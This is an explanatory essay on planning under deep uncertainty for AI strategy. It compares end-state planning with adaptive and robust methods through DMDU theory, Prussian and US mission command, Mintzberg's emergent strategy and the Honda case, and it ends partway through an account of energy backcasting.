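# Planning for AI under deep uncertainty: adaptive and robust methods compared with fixing an end state first

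## Two ways to plan, and what makes uncertainty deep

Planning under deep uncertainty means deciding what to do now when planners do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different futures are, or which outcomes to prefer. Military staffs, water authorities and energy companies have long faced such decisions, and policymakers working on artificial intelligence (AI) now face them too. Their methods fall into two broad families, which differ in what the planner settles first.

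Suppose two planners are each responsible for a city's water supply in 2060. One decides that by then the city will get all its water from desalinated seawater, and works backwards. The last desalination plant must open by 2055, so construction must start by 2048, so the city needs the land by 2035, so the council must raise the money soon. The other planner doesn't decide what the supply will look like in 2060. She repairs leaking mains, which is useful in any climate, and buys an option on a coastal site. She also writes down that if the reservoir falls below half in three summers out of five, the city will start building a desalination plant.

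Working back from 2060 is end-state planning, which means choosing the desired final condition first and then working out present actions from it. In AI strategy, a theory of victory is a desired end state and an account of how to reach it. The planner with the option on the site uses adaptive planning. She commits to some near-term actions and decides in advance which developments would make her change course.

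End-state planning can work over long periods. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) give the Cold War as an example in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study. At its start, the United States and its allies set out to contain Soviet communism until it collapsed from its own contradictions, and some 40 years later it did. Lempert and his colleagues credit luck as well as planning, and note that the policy governments carried out often differed from the original design.

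Adaptive planners have goals too. The policy analyst Warren Walker, in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012* (2011), compares an adaptive policy to a ship on a long ocean voyage, whose captain fixes the port before sailing and changes the route as storms and icebergs appear. So the two families differ in how much of the future a planner specifies. Many versions of the city in 2060 would satisfy the goal of "enough water at a bearable price", but very few would satisfy "all water from the sea".

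### From risk to deep uncertainty

The study of decisions under deep uncertainty starts from the distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. A fire insurer cannot tell which houses will burn this year, but it can tell roughly how many in a hundred thousand will, and by pooling the policies it turns an unknown loss into a fairly steady cost. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to be grouped this way. A manufacturer judging whether a new kind of product will sell has an opinion, perhaps a good one, but no record of similar cases to check it against.

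Knight added a caveat that weakens the distinction. He wrote that someone facing a single decision acts the same way whether or not the odds can be measured, because the person turns an opinion into odds and treats them like any others. But he added that sensible people rarely see a decision as wholly isolated, since a loss in one case may be made good in another. He made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life, where offsetting losses across cases doesn't help even someone who knows the odds.

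Lempert and colleagues took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a 2001 talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow about climate policy, and gave it a definition of their own. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

1. Which model describes how the parts of the system affect one another. In climate policy, this includes how changes in natural processes turn into higher temperatures and economic damage.
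2. Which probabilities to put on the main unknowns in the model, such as the chance that new technology will make it much cheaper to cut greenhouse gas emissions.
3. How to value the outcomes. Someone who cares most about income in rich countries and someone who cares most about the environment can accept the same forecast and still rank the policies differently.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* page still uses these three parts, and the methods designed for deep uncertainty go by the same name, usually shortened to DMDU. The definition is broader than Knight's distinction, which concerns only probabilities, because it counts disagreement as well as ignorance. If two ministries are confident in forecasts that contradict each other, the decision they share is still deeply uncertain.

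*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) sets out the standard theory of choice as a table. The rows are the available actions, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the consequence of one action in one state. The decision-maker gives each state a probability and each consequence a value, multiplies the two, adds up each row and picks the action with the highest total. Under deep uncertainty, planners may lack an agreed model to fill in the cells, agreed probabilities to weight the columns, or agreed values to score the consequences. Helgeson adds that they may not know which actions are open to them, now or later.

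More research does not always close these gaps. Kwakkel's *Managing deep uncertainty* traces them to inherent limits on predicting complex systems, to stakeholders who disagree about what the problem is, and to systems that keep changing. According to Lempert and colleagues, if an analyst relies on a best guess anyway, either the parties reject the assumptions and the process stalls, or they accept them and adopt a plan that fails at the first surprise.

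### Two scales of uncertainty

Many hard decisions are not deeply uncertain, and planners use scales of uncertainty to choose a method that suits each decision. *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, by the McKinsey consultants Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie (1997), presents one of the two best-known scales. It sorts business decisions by what remains unknown after the best possible analysis.

| Level | What managers can know | Example | Suggested methods |
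|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A clear enough future | One forecast, precise enough to act on | An airline facing a low-cost competitor at one of its hubs | Market research, study of rivals' costs, a single cash-flow forecast |
| 2. Alternate futures | A few distinct outcomes, perhaps with probabilities | American long-distance telephone companies in late 1995, waiting to see whether Congress would deregulate local service | Decision analysis, option valuation, game theory |
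| 3. A range of futures | A continuous range with no natural scenarios inside it | A European consumer-goods company entering India, where its market penetration might be anywhere from 10% to 30% | Scenario planning, technology forecasting |
| 4. True ambiguity | No range, and perhaps not even the relevant variables | Companies considering investment in Russia in 1992, with property law still unsettled | Analogies with similar markets, pattern recognition |

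The consultants estimate that at least half of all strategy problems are at level 2 or 3, and most of the rest are at level 1. Level 4 problems are rare and usually temporary. By 1997, for example, the Russian decision had become a level 3 problem for most industries. The consultants complain that executives recognise only the extremes. Some hide their doubts behind a single forecast, while others declare the future unpredictable and go by instinct.

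Walker and six colleagues published the other scale in 2003, mainly for public policy, and Walker presented it again in his 2011 lecture. At level 1, planners treat uncertainty as unimportant, as a city does when it schedules next month's rubbish collection. They use the past as a guide, calculate the best plan and check how much it changes when they vary the inputs.

At level 2, planners know the probabilities, which is risk in Knight's sense. Walker's example comes from his own work for the New York fire department in the early 1970s. His team used alarm records from 1967 to 1969 to predict how often an alarm from each street box in the Bronx would mean a burning building. The prediction was under 0.5% for one box and almost 32% for another about three blocks away on the same street. In 1970 the two boxes produced about the same number of alarms, but the low-risk box had no building fires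 and the high-risk box had 25, of which 12 were serious. Under the old rules, the department would have sent all the nearest crews to an alarm at the low-risk box, leaving none close by if the other rang minutes later. It changed the rules to send fewer crews to boxes with a low chance of a serious fire. This policy works only while the pattern of alarms stays the same.

At level 3, there are many plausible futures and no probabilities for them. Planners write scenarios and look for a fixed plan that gives acceptable results in most of them. Lempert and colleagues recount that Shell coped better with the fall in oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already worked through a scenario that included one. Walker worries that nobody can tell whether the scenarios cover 95% of the possible futures or far fewer. At level 4, planners know only that they don't know what the future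 holds. Walker cites the financial crisis of 2008, when trouble in American mortgages spread through credit markets and banks into a world recession that few had expected. For this level, he recommends starting with a basic policy, monitoring events and changing the policy in ways prepared beforehand.

On both scales, forecasts work well enough at level 1. Walker thinks level 4 cases are becoming common, while the consultants think they are rare, perhaps because a company's next investment is narrower than a public policy meant to last for decades. They also disagree about what to do at level 4. Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie (2000), in a version of the article adapted for McKinsey and also titled *Strategy under uncertainty*, argue that companies trying to shape a market may find higher returns and lower risks at level 4 than at levels 2 and 3. When no company knows the best strategy, one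 that offers a clear picture of the industry's future can get the others to coordinate around it.

That is an argument for fixing an end state where uncertainty is greatest. It rests on thin evidence from consulting experience and a few cases. One of these, the Malaysian prime minister's attempt to shape Asia's multimedia industry, was still under way when they wrote. But the mechanism is believable wherever the outcome depends on what other people expect, and Walker's advice to monitor and adapt does not address it.

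### Robust, adaptive and resilient

"Robust", "adaptive" and "resilient" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A robust plan performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, even if it is the best plan in none of them. For the city, a reservoir large enough for every plausible drought is robust. An adaptive plan is designed to be changed as people learn more, like a desalination plant that the city can build in stages. A resilient system recovers quickly after a failure. Emergency pipes from neighbouring towns make the city's system resilient because they restore supply within days of the reservoir running dry. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel, 2013) lists resistance, meaning planning for the worst case, as a separate category.

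A plan can have one of these properties without the others. A bridge can be robust without being adaptive, because engineers design it to withstand a wide range of storms and earthquakes without later changes. For longer-term decisions, Lempert and colleagues regard adaptiveness as the most common route to robustness, because people learn along the way. But an adaptive plan can still fail if the change comes too late, and resilience doesn't help when a failure leaves nothing to recover.

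Flexibility has drawbacks. Lempert and colleagues warn that officials can feign it to put off a hard choice or leave it to a successor. Being unable to change course also sometimes wins concessions. They cite the economist Thomas Schelling on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves first loses. A driver who plainly cannot swerve has the advantage. Courtney and colleagues add that in business, waiting for the future to become clear can give competitors an opening.

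An adaptive plan also needs signposts, which are observable developments that planners follow to see which future is arriving. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which a prepared action must start. For the city, the signpost is the reservoir's summer level, and the trigger is a level below half in three summers out of five.

Planners can choose signposts by working back from failure instead of from a goal. Helgeson retells an example by Brown and colleagues, based on the reservoirs that supply Boston. They set a standard of a 95% chance of meeting demand in full in any given year, then calculated which combinations of temperature and rainfall would push the existing reservoirs below it. Planners then need to judge only whether the climate will reach one of those combinations, which requires much less climate science than a detailed regional forecast. However, this method does not show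 how bad a shortage would be.

A plan's regret in a given future is the difference between its result and the result the best available plan would have had. If the rains return and the desalination plant stands idle, the city's regret is the money that the best alternative would have saved. Regret differs from harm because it is zero when every plan fails equally, even in a severe drought with terrible results.

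### The question for AI

In AI strategy, the lasting state of the world that a strategy aims for is called the endgame. The question is whether people responsible for AI should choose an endgame and derive their actions from it, or prefer actions that would work acceptably well across many futures and decide beforehand what would make them change course. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series of articles on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the second approach and offers DMDU methods to AI governance researchers. But the main questions about advanced AI involve different levels of uncertainty, so one method may not suit them all.

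Evidence for any planning method is hard to come by. Walker cites Dewar and colleagues at RAND, who argued in 1993 that short-term results cannot prove a method works, and that following a single plan for years cannot either unless a competing plan runs in parallel. Containment succeeded, for example, but we cannot compare it with a different approach to the same Cold War. A useful comparison therefore has to name the conditions under which each way of planning does better. End-state planning depends partly on whether the parties can agree on a destination and whether committing to it leads others to join. The conditions for adaptive planning include whether signposts appear early enough for a response to be ready, and whether people can still correct a mistake after noticing it. AI harms that come too fast to answer, or that nobody can undo, would test adaptive planning most severely.

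## Mission command: a fixed purpose and freedom in how to reach it (from 1806)

Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. The Prussian army developed it in the nineteenth century to deal with battles that did not go as planned. German officers came to call it *Auftragstaktik*, from *Auftrag*, a task or mission.

### From Jena to Moltke

On 14 October 1806, Napoleon's army crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. Sonnenberger (2013), in *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, quotes the historian Robert Citino's description of Jena. Marshal Lannes had seized a bridgehead over the river Saale on his own initiative the night before, and during the battle Marshal Ney pushed his troops into the French line without orders. This was risky because he got ahead of the neighbouring units, which had to fight their way up to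 him. The Prussian infantry halted within range of French skirmishers and formed a line as if on parade. Weber writes in *The Reorganization of the Prussian Army After 1807* that only this defeat convinced King Friedrich Wilhelm III that reform was urgent.

Armies had become too large for the old way of commanding them. Frederick the Great never led more than about 60,000 men in one battle, and he could hope to direct them from a hilltop. The mass armies that followed the French Revolution had to march in separate columns to find enough road and food, and came together only to fight. Later in the nineteenth century, deadlier rifles and artillery forced troops to spread out on the battlefield as well. An officer at the front often knew more than the general behind him, and a detailed order could be out of date before it arrived.

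*Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual for its own version of *Auftragstaktik*, describes the method as a direct result of the reforms after Jena, which it misdates to 1809. The historian David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, instead dates its beginnings to December 1858, when Prince William, the new regent, ordered his generals to oppose premature interference by superiors because it spoiled officers' love of the service and kept them from learning independence. The drill regulations that Sonnenberger describes support the later date. In 1812 the Prussian army recognised that a soldier in a skirmish line was mostly on his own, but its 1847 regulations were almost twice as long and more mechanical. The defeat at Jena made reform possible, but independence did not become policy for another half-century.

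Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wrote in "On Strategy" (1871) that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the ..." (translated by Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell, quoted on the site WIST). He reasoned that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can foresee what will follow.

People usually shorten this to "no plan survives contact with the enemy", which is a stronger claim. The German sentence, as printed in another quotation collection, *Helmuth Moltke citáty*, includes the words *mit einiger Sicherheit*, "with some degree of certainty". Moltke was describing how far ahead a plan can be reliable. He thought staffs could calculate how to mobilise and assemble an army, and that they should plan that part closely and leave the rest to commanders on the spot. According to his 1869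 instructions for commanders of large units, "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be".

Many officers objected. Stahel describes the "normal-tacticians", among them the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, who wanted standard procedures binding on everyone. They doubted that an army could concentrate its firepower if each junior officer improvised. The army rejected their view in its 1888 regulations, and in 1906 it went further by requiring a subordinate to change or disobey an order if his superior could not have known the circumstances or if events had made the order outdated. The subordinate had to report what he had done and take full responsibility for it. The army also told its leaders that failing to act was worse than choosing the wrong action.

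### How the American version works

The US Army still uses the 2019 manual's principles, and *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) treats them as current doctrine. The Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence on 30 June 2026 but moved the centre's staff and functions to another command (Stenson, 2026, *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence*).

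At the heart of the method is the commander's intent, a statement that the commander writes personally and keeps to a brief paragraph. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It may have three parts:

- the purpose, meaning the wider reason for the operation and how it serves the higher commander's aims;
- the key tasks, which the force as a whole must carry out, such as holding a piece of ground;
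- the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends, for the force itself, the enemy, the terrain and civilians.

Suppose a division's purpose is to cut off an enemy's retreat, and it has to cross a river to do so. Its key tasks are to secure a crossing and silence the guns that can reach it. In the end state, the division holds the far bank and the enemy has no road out. A battalion that finds the bridge destroyed can look for a ford without asking anyone. If it had been ordered only to take the bridge, it would have to stop and wait for new orders.

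General Ulysses Grant gave General William Sherman an order of this kind in April 1864, during the American Civil War. He told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as he could reach. Grant declined to set a campaign plan but asked to see Sherman's. In his reply, Sherman restated the aim in his own words and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against other Union forces. Grant could then check that they understood the aim the same way before either army moved.

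The U.S. Army lists seven principles, of which commander's intent is one.

| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Competence | Training, schooling and experience have made people good at their jobs, and commanders judge how good before they delegate |
| Mutual trust | Commanders rely on their subordinates' judgement, and subordinates expect support for sound decisions |
| Shared understanding | Everyone has a common picture of the situation and the purpose, though not necessarily the same solution |
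| Commander's intent | Everyone knows the purpose and the desired end state |
| Mission orders | Orders state the results to reach and only as much coordination as the units need |
| Disciplined initiative | Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act within the intent |
| Risk acceptance | Commanders take risks they have estimated, and avoid gambles |

Under this doctrine, subordinates have a duty to use disciplined initiative. Before departing from the plan, they weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting coordination across the wider operation, and consider whether the change serves the higher commander's intent. They consult the commander if there is time. If unsure whether to consult or to seize a passing opportunity, they should act, provided they stay within the intent. Commanders also vary how much freedom they give. Landing troops by helicopter requires tight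 control because units must time their actions closely, while pursuing a beaten enemy leaves much more room for initiative.

Mission command therefore still sets an end state, as part of the intent, which serves a political purpose set by national authorities. Commanders leave open how to reach it, and they prepare for changes of plan with "branches", which are alternatives within the current operation, and "sequels", which are operations that might follow it. Mission command thus combines the fixed goal of the end-state planner for the city's water supply with the changeable steps of the adaptive planner. This is possible partly because most military end states cover a single operation, over a much shorter period than a city's water plan for 2060.

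Competence, trust and a shared understanding take years to build, and armies often lack them. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, an American military base, General Townsend said that many in the Army found mission command "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead.

Better communications can also weaken the method. Berntsen and colleagues studied American forces between 1989 and 1993 and found that satellite navigation and night-vision equipment mostly helped small units act for themselves, while networked surveillance reduced trust between levels of command. They selected the doctrines, technologies and operations and scored them as −1, 0 or +1, so the result depends heavily on their judgement. A study by Marco Sigg, reported by Stahel, offers some historical support. It found that independent action was rare at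 the lower levels of three German divisions in the Second World War, partly because radio let superiors direct their units closely.

### Königgrätz and the Marne

Initiative saved a plan at the battle of Königgrätz on 3 July 1866. The evening before, patrols from the Prussian First Army had found a large Austrian force, and the army's commander prepared to attack in the morning. Moltke, woken with the news, concluded that the whole Austrian army was there and that First Army would fail if it attacked alone. He decided to have First Army hold the Austrians from the front while Second Army struck their right flank.

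The battle now depended on how soon Second Army arrived. General von Bonin, who commanded one of its corps, had permission to advance before his superior's orders reached him, but he waited for them. They came by 7:45 in the morning, and his leading troops did not move until 9:30 and arrived at 4:30 in the afternoon. General Constantin von Alvensleben of the 1st Guards Division marched towards the sound of the guns without waiting for orders, and brought relief around noon, when Prussian units in the Swiepwald forest were close to defeat.

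Sonnenberger takes this account from examples that the Prussian General Staff published to encourage initiative, and he mentions that he is descended from Alvensleben. Some of the praise may therefore be generous, but the difference in arrival times is large. Alvensleben also needed to know very little to make a good decision. Prussian armies marched separately in order to fight together, he could hear where the fighting was, and more troops on the Austrian flank would help under almost any version of the plan. Bonin's delay suggests that officers must be willing to use their freedom to act, as well as have it.

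Initiative helped to wreck Germany's plan in 1914. The German First, Second and Third Armies were to swing through the French left flank and drive the French army back towards Alsace, Lorraine and the Swiss border. The chief of staff, Moltke's nephew and namesake, had his headquarters in Luxembourg, too far from the advance for him to control it. He received no reports from First or Second Army on 1 and 2 September, and on the evening of the 2nd he changed the plan based on guesswork. Second Army was now to envelop the French between Verdun and Paris, and First Army was to follow and protect its flank.

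Meanwhile, First Army's commander, General Alexander von Kluck, had decided on his own to turn and attack the flank of the French Fifth Army. He told headquarters on 4 September. His turn blocked Second Army's advance and exposed the whole German movement to an attack from Paris. Moltke ordered both armies to halt and guard the flank, and told Third Army to close a gap in the line. Third Army's commander instead rested his troops on 5 September, as he had already planned, and the gap grew to 30 kilometres. The French attacked from Paris that day. French and British troops then pushed into the gaps between the German armies, which began to retreat on 9 September.

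Kluck's turn was one of several causes. First Army was exhausted and 140 kilometres from its nearest railhead, and Sonnenberger also blames the confused command arrangements. Kluck's decision might have been sensible for an army fighting alone, but it was dangerous here because each army's safety depended on the positions of the others, which he did not know. In East Prussia the previous month, General Hermann von François had disregarded his orders and attacked the Russians at the border without telling his headquarters. He did much less damage because the German army there had no neighbouring armies to expose.

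The elder Moltke had dealt with a similar problem in 1870, at the start of the war with France. General von Steinmetz was supposed to lead First Army around the French flank, but he took the direct route to the enemy at Spicheren, blocked roads reserved for Second Army and ruined a plan to encircle the French near the border. Moltke then had the royal headquarters assign the armies' roads and directions, and gave the commanders more freedom again later in August. He could correct the error because he was close enough to learn of it in time and still had the authority to restrict his commanders, whereas his nephew had that authority but learned of Kluck's turn too late.

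### North stars and the single commander

Companies have something similar to a commander's intent in the "north star", a lasting goal that every team pursues in its own way. A hospital group might choose "no patient catches an infection here" and let each ward work out its own routine. The similarity does not prove that managers borrowed the idea from the army. Fabius Maximus (2010), a blog, argues that bureaucratic long-term planning, which shaped both corporations and armies in the industrial age, works in a stable environment but is too slow for war. This is an opinion, not backed by any comparison of companies.

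A north star often lacks an end state. Officers can see whether the division has crossed the river, but a company may pursue its north star indefinitely. A related approach in management is called "umbrella strategy", and AI strategists have proposed goals that are just as broad. A broad goal lasts longer than a precise one because fewer events make it obsolete, but it also rules out less. Stahel notes that by the Second World War, senior German officers often pursued their own plans under the pretext of following orders "to destroy the enemy". Sigg attributes such behaviour to ambition, rivalry and resentment of superiors, among other causes. The breadth of the order also made it hard for superiors to show that these officers had disobeyed it.

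Mission command also depends on someone having the authority to set the purpose. The US Army defines command and control as the authority of "a properly designated commander", and its manual specifies that an individual commands, not an organisation or a headquarters. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British and allied troops in Burma, let others write his operation orders but drafted the paragraph on his intention himself. He called it "the one overriding expression of will" that must govern everything else in the order. Commanders may have no authority over civilian agencies, charities and private companies, so the Army relies on dialogue and consensus with them.

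Mission command suits uncertainty about the situation and allows people to disagree about means. It helps much less when the parties disagree about which outcomes they want, which is one of the conditions that make uncertainty deep. A commander can settle such a disagreement among subordinates with an order, but rival governments and competing companies have no common superior to give one.

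## Emergent strategy and backcasting: two answers to failed forecasts (1959 to the 1990s)

Government officials often have to act without the agreed purpose that a commander can set. *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959) describes how they manage. Lindblom, an American political scientist, imagined an administrator making policy on inflation. The administrator could begin by listing everything society values that inflation might affect, such as full employment, business profits and the safety of small savings, and working out how much of one is worth how much of another. The administrator would then compare every possible policy, from abolishing markets to abolishing all controls. Lindblom called this the root method because it starts from fundamentals each time.

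Alternatively, the administrator could aim to keep prices level, keep one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. The administrator would then try the best of these and expect to return to the problem soon. This is the branch method, or "muddling through". Lindblom argued that the root method works only for very simple problems and that most decision-makers use the branch method for the rest.

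The branch method also helps when people want different things. Lindblom observed that they can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals could support extending old-age insurance to strengthen the welfare system, while conservatives supported it to weaken union demands for private pensions. In this case, people could act despite disagreeing about how to value outcomes, which is one of the three sources of deep uncertainty.

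By the mid-1970s, the forecasts behind many comprehensive plans were failing. Lovins (1976) complained in *Energy Strategy* that as recently as 1972 American federal agencies had forecast energy demand without allowing for the effect of prices or for energy saving. Electricity companies made a similar mistake when they borrowed heavily to build power stations for the demand they expected, then raised prices to pay for them. Customers responded by using less than forecast, which left the companies with spare capacity and even higher costs per unit sold.

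Planners drew opposite lessons from failures of this kind. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued that organisations often find good strategies by acting and learning, without having planned them. Lovins, a physicist who worked for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, argued that planners should choose a future and work back from it. Mintzberg began his research in about 1971, before the 1973 oil shock, so the failed energy forecasts did not prompt it. But those failures made the same weakness in planning hard to ignore.

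### Strategies that nobody planned

Mintzberg (1979) defined a strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". Researchers can therefore identify an organisation's strategy from what it did, whatever it had planned. *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978) applies this approach to the carmaker Volkswagen from 1937 to 1972 and to American policy in Vietnam from 1950 to 1973.

He used five terms to compare plans with results. Suppose a city council decides to build two desalination plants. It builds the first but runs out of money for the second. Meanwhile, engineers in several districts, unaware of one another, deal with local shortages by recycling waste water, until recycling supplies a third of the city.

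- The intended strategy is what the leaders planned, which here means two plants.
- The deliberate strategy is the part of the plan that they carried out, the first plant.
- The unrealised strategy is the part that came to nothing, the second plant.
- The emergent strategy is a consistent pattern that nobody planned beforehand, the recycling.
- The realised strategy is what the organisation ended up doing, one plant plus recycling.

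Mintzberg and Waters (1985) treated "deliberate" and "emergent" as ends of a scale and placed eight types of strategy along it. The table lists them roughly from most deliberate to most emergent.

| Type | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|
| Planned | Leaders write precise plans and enforce them with budgets and controls |
| Entrepreneurial | One leader has a personal vision and can change it at will |
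| Ideological | Members share a vision and hold one another to it |
| Umbrella | Leaders set boundaries or broad targets, and others decide how to act within them |
| Process | Leaders control matters such as hiring and structure, and leave the content of strategy to others |
| Unconnected | One part of the organisation follows its own pattern, with or without the leaders' approval |
| Consensus | People adjust to one another until they converge on a pattern |
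| Imposed | Outside forces dictate what the organisation does |

The umbrella strategy matters most for planning under uncertainty because leaders can choose it deliberately. A city council might let each district find its own water, provided that no new source costs more than a set price or drains a river below a set level. The council plans these limits, and the pattern of supply within them emerges from the districts' choices. A commander's intent also leaves the means open, but it includes an end state, whereas an umbrella strategy may do no more than rule out some options.

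According to the training publisher Mind Tools, Mintzberg recommended mixtures like this because a purely deliberate strategy leaves no room for learning and a purely emergent one gives up management control. Most companies already use some such mixture, according to *Intended and Realized Strategies*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University. Headquarters sets principles, performance targets and spending limits, and each division's managers experiment within them.

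Mintzberg and Waters recognised a weakness in the scale. The same strategy can sit at either end depending on whose intentions count, so anyone who calls a strategy emergent has to say for whom. The recycling in the example is emergent for the council but deliberate for the engineers in each district.

### The two accounts of Honda

Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market is the standard example of an emergent strategy. Honda, founded in Japan in 1948, opened a subsidiary in Los Angeles in 1959. Its American sales grew from 1,315 motorcycles in 1960 to 227,600 in 1965. Scholars have argued ever since about how much of this success Honda planned.

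The planned account comes from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which the British government hired to explain the collapse of Britain's motorcycle industry. In its 1975 report, BCG traced Honda's success to large sales of small motorcycles in Japan in the 1950s. These sales lowered Honda's costs, so it could enter the American market cheaply, build up sales there and repeat the process with larger machines. By 1974 Honda had 43% of the American market for medium and large motorcycles, while the British share had fallen from 11% to 1% in six years. Teachers at Harvard Business School then based a case study on the report, in which Honda appears to have followed a clear plan from the start.

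But the report offers little evidence of such a plan. Mair (1999), in *Learning from Japan*, points out that BCG focused mainly on the late 1960s and early 1970s and gave only two short passages to Honda's arrival in America. BCG also had no figures for Honda's costs, so it inferred them from the company's falling prices.

Richard Pascale, another management scholar, interviewed the Honda executives who had run the American launch and published their account in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, the subsidiary's first president, told him that "we had no strategy" beyond seeing whether Honda could sell something in America. He had guessed at a target of 10% of American motorcycle imports. His superior in Japan, Takeo Fujisawa, gave him a $1 million budget without asking about profits or deadlines.

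The team divided its first stock equally among four models and expected the larger ones to sell best. But Americans rode farther and faster than the Japanese, and in 1960 the larger machines began to leak oil and their clutches began to fail. That left the Super Cub, a light 50cc motorcycle that traditional dealers did not much want. The team started to offer it through sports shops, hardware shops and lawnmower repairers, and it sold very well. In 1963 Honda adopted the advertising slogan "You meet the nicest people on a Honda", which Kawashima had opposed until his sales director persuaded him.

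Pascale's interviews are good evidence that Kawashima's team had no detailed plan for the American market, but weaker evidence about Honda as a whole. The executives were recalling events from more than 20 years earlier, and Fujisawa, the company's chief strategist, had made several important decisions in Japan. In 1960 Honda opened a factory there to mass-produce the Super Cub, and Fujisawa wrote that the plant would help Honda grow into an international company. Mair adds that Honda had already bypassed traditional dealers in Japan by selling through bicycle shops. He also cites a history of the company according to which Fujisawa intended the Super Cub for America from the outset.

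Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron (2016), in *Decision-Making by Precedent and the Founding of American Honda*, tried to settle the matter with new evidence. They interviewed Takayuki Kobayashi, the last surviving member of the original team, and studied interviews Honda recorded with Kawashima in 1998. They were particularly interested in an offer from Montgomery Ward, an American department store, to sell 650 Super Cubs a year. Kawashima turned it down without consulting Fujisawa, even though Honda was struggling at the time.

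A manager who was simply seizing opportunities would have accepted. Kawashima, however, had worked under Fujisawa, who had ended a profitable contract with a large customer in Japan because he did not want to depend on its production plans. Casadesus-Masanell and Heilbron conclude that Kawashima did what he thought Fujisawa would have done. If so, he acted somewhat like a subordinate who takes disciplined initiative because he knows his commander's mind, and the decision was neither deliberate nor emergent in Mintzberg's sense. But their case rests partly on the similarity between the two men's choices, and Kawashima could have had his own reasons to distrust large distributors.

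The strategy scholar Richard Rumelt, whom they quote, thought that neither side had proved its case. BCG's data do not show that Honda intended the result, and Pascale's interviews do not rule out a coherent plan over the 20 years to 1980. The British economist Kay (2004) doubts that anyone can separate luck from design in a success like this, even with hindsight. Honda's experience does show that a company can succeed in a new market after misjudging which product will sell, provided that it has other products to offer and changes course quickly.

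### The dispute between Mintzberg and Ansoff

Igor Ansoff, a leading advocate of formal corporate planning, answered Mintzberg in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991. He accepted that companies could learn by trial and error where markets changed slowly. But he argued that in fast-changing markets, a company that waited for a strategy to emerge would launch its new product after a rival with more foresight had already taken the customers. Planning would give a company a head start when markets changed faster than it could respond.

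Mintzberg replied with the Honda case, arguing that proper planners would have rejected small motorcycles for America at the outset and so lost the product that succeeded. He said companies needed both planning and learning, but learning had to come first, and he scored the contest 1–0 to learning. He had been more cautious in 1987, admitting that his description of Honda's blunders was overstated and that reality lay between the two extremes.

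Michael Goold, who had worked on the BCG report, objected that the British motorcycle companies were almost bankrupt in 1975 and could not afford to try one model after another until something sold. Honda could survive its early mistakes in America because it had a large business in Japan. Goold thought analysis was useful for testing strategies but conceded that it was not useful for inventing them. Mintzberg (1996) collected the rival accounts in *The “Honda Effect” Revisited*, where the contributors still disagreed.

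Emergent strategy is also difficult to use as advice. An emergent strategy is a pattern that becomes visible only after people have made enough decisions to form it, so a manager cannot choose one in advance. Managers can at most plan the conditions for one, by setting boundaries, encouraging experiments and looking out for patterns worth supporting.

The evidence for emergence probably also suffers from survivorship bias. The number of Japanese motorcycle makers grew tenfold in the five years after Honda was founded, and at one time there were about 60 in the region around Tokyo alone. Many of them must have improvised too, but most disappeared, and strategy scholars wrote about Honda. Researchers can usually compare a failed plan with its result because the plan was written down, but failed improvisation may leave no record of a strategy. Without knowing how many companies improvised and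 failed, we cannot tell whether improvisation improved Honda's chances.

Scholars even left out failures at Honda itself. Mair describes how its American sales fell in 1966 from an average of 20,000 motorcycles a month to as few as 2,000, leaving about 300,000 unsold. Fujisawa blamed complacency about the Super Cub, whose design Honda had not updated. The company recovered by selling larger motorcycles, the kind it had expected to sell in 1959.

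Lindblom's influence has lasted on both sides of the argument. When the economist John Kay reopened a collection of classic articles on business strategy that Ansoff had edited, he found that only Lindblom's *The Science of Muddling Through* was still widely cited.

### Backcasting step by step

Backcasting is a form of end-state planning that energy researchers developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. In his 1976 article, Lovins compared two paths for American energy up to 2025. The "hard path" continued the trend of the time, with growing demand and large coal and nuclear power stations. On the "soft path", the country would use energy more efficiently and move to renewable sources, with some cleaner uses of coal during the transition.

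John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982) and divided it into six steps. Lovins's earlier figures, which he called illustrative, show how the steps work.

1. Set the goal and its limits. By 2025 the United States would get virtually all its energy from renewable sources. It would phase out nuclear power, and people would not have to give up comfort.
2. Describe how the country uses energy now. In 1976 it used about 75 quadrillion British thermal units a year, or 75 "quads". Of the energy that reached users, 58% provided heat and 38% provided motion. Only about 8% had to be electricity.
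3. Outline the future economy. Lovins assumed that Americans could become twice as well off while using the same amount of delivered energy.
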